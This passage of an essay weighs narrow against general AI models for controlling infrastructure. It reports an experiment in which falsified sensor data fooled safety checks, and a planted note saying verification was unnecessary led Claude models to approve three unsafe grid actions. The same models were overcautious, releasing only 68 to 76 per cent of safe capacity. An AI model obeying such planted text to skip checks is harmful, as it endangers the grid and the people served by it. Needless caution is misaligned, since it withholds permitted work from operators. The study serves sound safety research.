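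*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) comes closer to control. Its automated AI workflow analyzed three existing programs, wrote its own specifications and produced more than 1,200 checked theorems. It found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, though finding bugs is much easier than proving that none remain.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right property and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but their point applies to the tank, where correct code cannot prevent an overflow if the level sensor has come loose. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs repeatedly turned up in the unverified code around verified components, while large verified parts had none. In a plant, the surrounding code includes the code that converts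 a sensor's electrical signal into metres.

### When the check relies on the same data as the model

A check can approve a dangerous action if it uses the same false readings as the model that proposed it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator limits how much each installation may export. Each request was to relax some of those limits, and it was unsafe if doing so would raise the voltage anywhere above 1.05 times its normal value.

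The operator's software had no access to the true state of the grid and had to estimate it from sensor data and equipment records. The check used the same estimate. Xia prepared 1,654 cases, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. Some contained falsified data from the solar installations, and others had ordinary mistakes in the records, such as a unit listed on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits that carry the supply).

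The standard check worked well on genuine data, approving 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejecting 3 per cent of safe ones. The table shows the results for falsified data.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved, falsified data (%) | Safe requests rejected, honest data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard check, with tests for bad data | 95 | 3 |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71 | 51 |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22 | 100 |
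| Standard check, asking the solar installations again | 94 | 3 |
| Independent meters and a small trial step | 3 | 22 |

The last row is Xia's remedy. The software reads a few customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel, and applies a simple test at each one:

y + Δv ≤ 1.05

Here y is the meter's voltage reading and Δv is the rise that the action should cause. Suppose the shared estimate is 1.035, the meter reads 1.046 and the expected rise is 0.010. The standard check calculates 1.045 and approves the request, while the independent check calculates 1.056 and rejects it. The software can also carry out a quarter or half of the action first and compare the actual rise with the expected one.

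The new readings have to be able to override the old ones. When Xia instead added the same readings to the general estimate, the false data outweighed them. That version approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, against 8 per cent for the direct test, with both set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

Attacks designed to defeat the remedy still got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, even after Xia had corrected a weakness that let through far more. When a unit was listed on the wrong phase, the remedy cut unsafe approvals only from 42 to 12 per cent, because the meters' phase labels come from the same faulty records. Xia tested one simulated grid under steady conditions, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. But the problem is general, because the Simplex architecture also depends on the monitor having accurate information about the plant's state, as Xia notes.

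Xia then put three Claude models in charge of the requests, with access to the independent meters but no compulsory check. A simple script that trusted the shared estimate carried out every unsafe request made with falsified data. The Claude models caused no violations in 174 such requests, because they usually read the meters and noticed that the figures didn't match. This is evidence for general models, since nobody had told them to make that comparison.

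However, the models did not make it reliably. When a planted note told them that verification was unnecessary, two of the three models approved a total of three unsafe requests. A compulsory check outside the model blocked all three requests. The models were also cautious, allowing only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra solar power that could safely have been released. The script allowed 96 per cent with the compulsory check in place.

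### How the options compare

The table compares these arrangements with a narrow model that has no outside check.

| | Narrow model alone | General model, each action checked | General model with a fallback | General model at design time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fewer ways to go off task; mistakes at the job remain | Blocks actions that break a stated limit, if the data is right | Covers any mistake made through the permitted commands, if a fallback exists and the data is right | No AI model at the plant; errors in the specification remain |
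| Running cost | Usually very low | A charge or computing cost for each decision | The same, plus upkeep of the fallback | Almost none after design |
| Response time | Usually well under a second | Seconds to minutes | The same for the model; fast for the fallback | As fast as conventional control |
| Network link | Not needed | Needed if the model runs remotely | The plant can lose the link safely | Not needed in operation |
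| Reliance on advice | Staff may trust a familiar tool in unfamiliar conditions | Staff may treat "passed the check" as "correct" | Staff may lose practice at running the plant | Staff may accept code they don't understand |

Running cost is rarely decisive. In Xia's study, one request cost from 0.2 cents with the smallest Claude model to about 7 cents with the largest. At one decision a minute, that is about $1,000 to $38,000 a year, which is small for a transmission company but not for a village waterworks.

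Slow responses also rule out some uses. In GridMind's tests, finding the critical lines took 25 to 93 seconds, depending on the language model. That is acceptable for planning tomorrow's maintenance, but equipment that disconnects a faulty line has to act in a fraction of a second. Getting independent evidence can be slow too. Xia notes that reading customers' meters on demand takes minutes.

Jin and colleagues reached their language models over remote connections, which many control networks would not allow. Rojas and colleagues suggest that a utility whose data must stay on its network run openly available models on its own computers. A fallback makes a remote model more acceptable, because a lost connection can trigger the switch just as any other failure would.

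The effect on staff is the least certain part of the comparison, because none of these experiments included human operators. Rafy mentions that repeated suggestions can lead operators to accept advice without enough thought. False rejections might instead lead them to start overriding the check. Suppose one in 20 requests near the voltage limit is unsafe and the check wrongly rejects 22 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would reject about 209 safe ones and nearly all of the 50 unsafe ones, so about four rejections in five would be false alarms. Xia reports that the independent test hardly ever rejects requests further from the limit, so a utility could reserve the test for close cases.

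### Whether a narrow model needs the same checks

A narrow model in charge of the valve also needs an outside check or a fallback, because it can still open the valve at the wrong time. Xia's main results apply to both kinds of model, because the checks were applied to each request in the same way regardless of what had proposed it. Since the owner has to pay for this protection with either model, its cost is not a reason to reject the general one.

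Premise 6 is therefore false where engineers can state the safety limits, measure them independently and prove that a fallback works. The hilltop tank is a clear case, because with a reliable switch and fallback, replacing a general model with a narrow one would do little more to prevent an overflow. The premise is more plausible for work whose errors no program can recognise, such as issuing work orders. Software can confirm that an order names a real pump, but not that the pump needs repair. But a narrow model may not be able to issue those orders if doing so involves reading technicians' notes.

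Narrowing still helps when the outside protection is incomplete. A model that can't write software or compose messages has fewer ways to exploit a gap in a check. A narrow model can also run quickly beside the equipment without a network link. However, if it handles unusual conditions worse than a general model, it would need the fallback more often, which could cancel out the benefit.

The two approaches combine well. At the pumping station, a general model could help engineers write and verify the switch and the fallback. A narrow model could then choose the cheapest hours for pumping, within the limits that the switch and fallback enforce. Another general model, with read-only access, could compare the sensor readings with technicians' notes and report any discrepancies to staff.

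The owner should avoid having the same model write both the controller and the check on it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A single model could misread the specification in the same way twice. The check is more likely to catch the error if an engineer writes the safety limits from the plant's drawings, without seeing the model's code.
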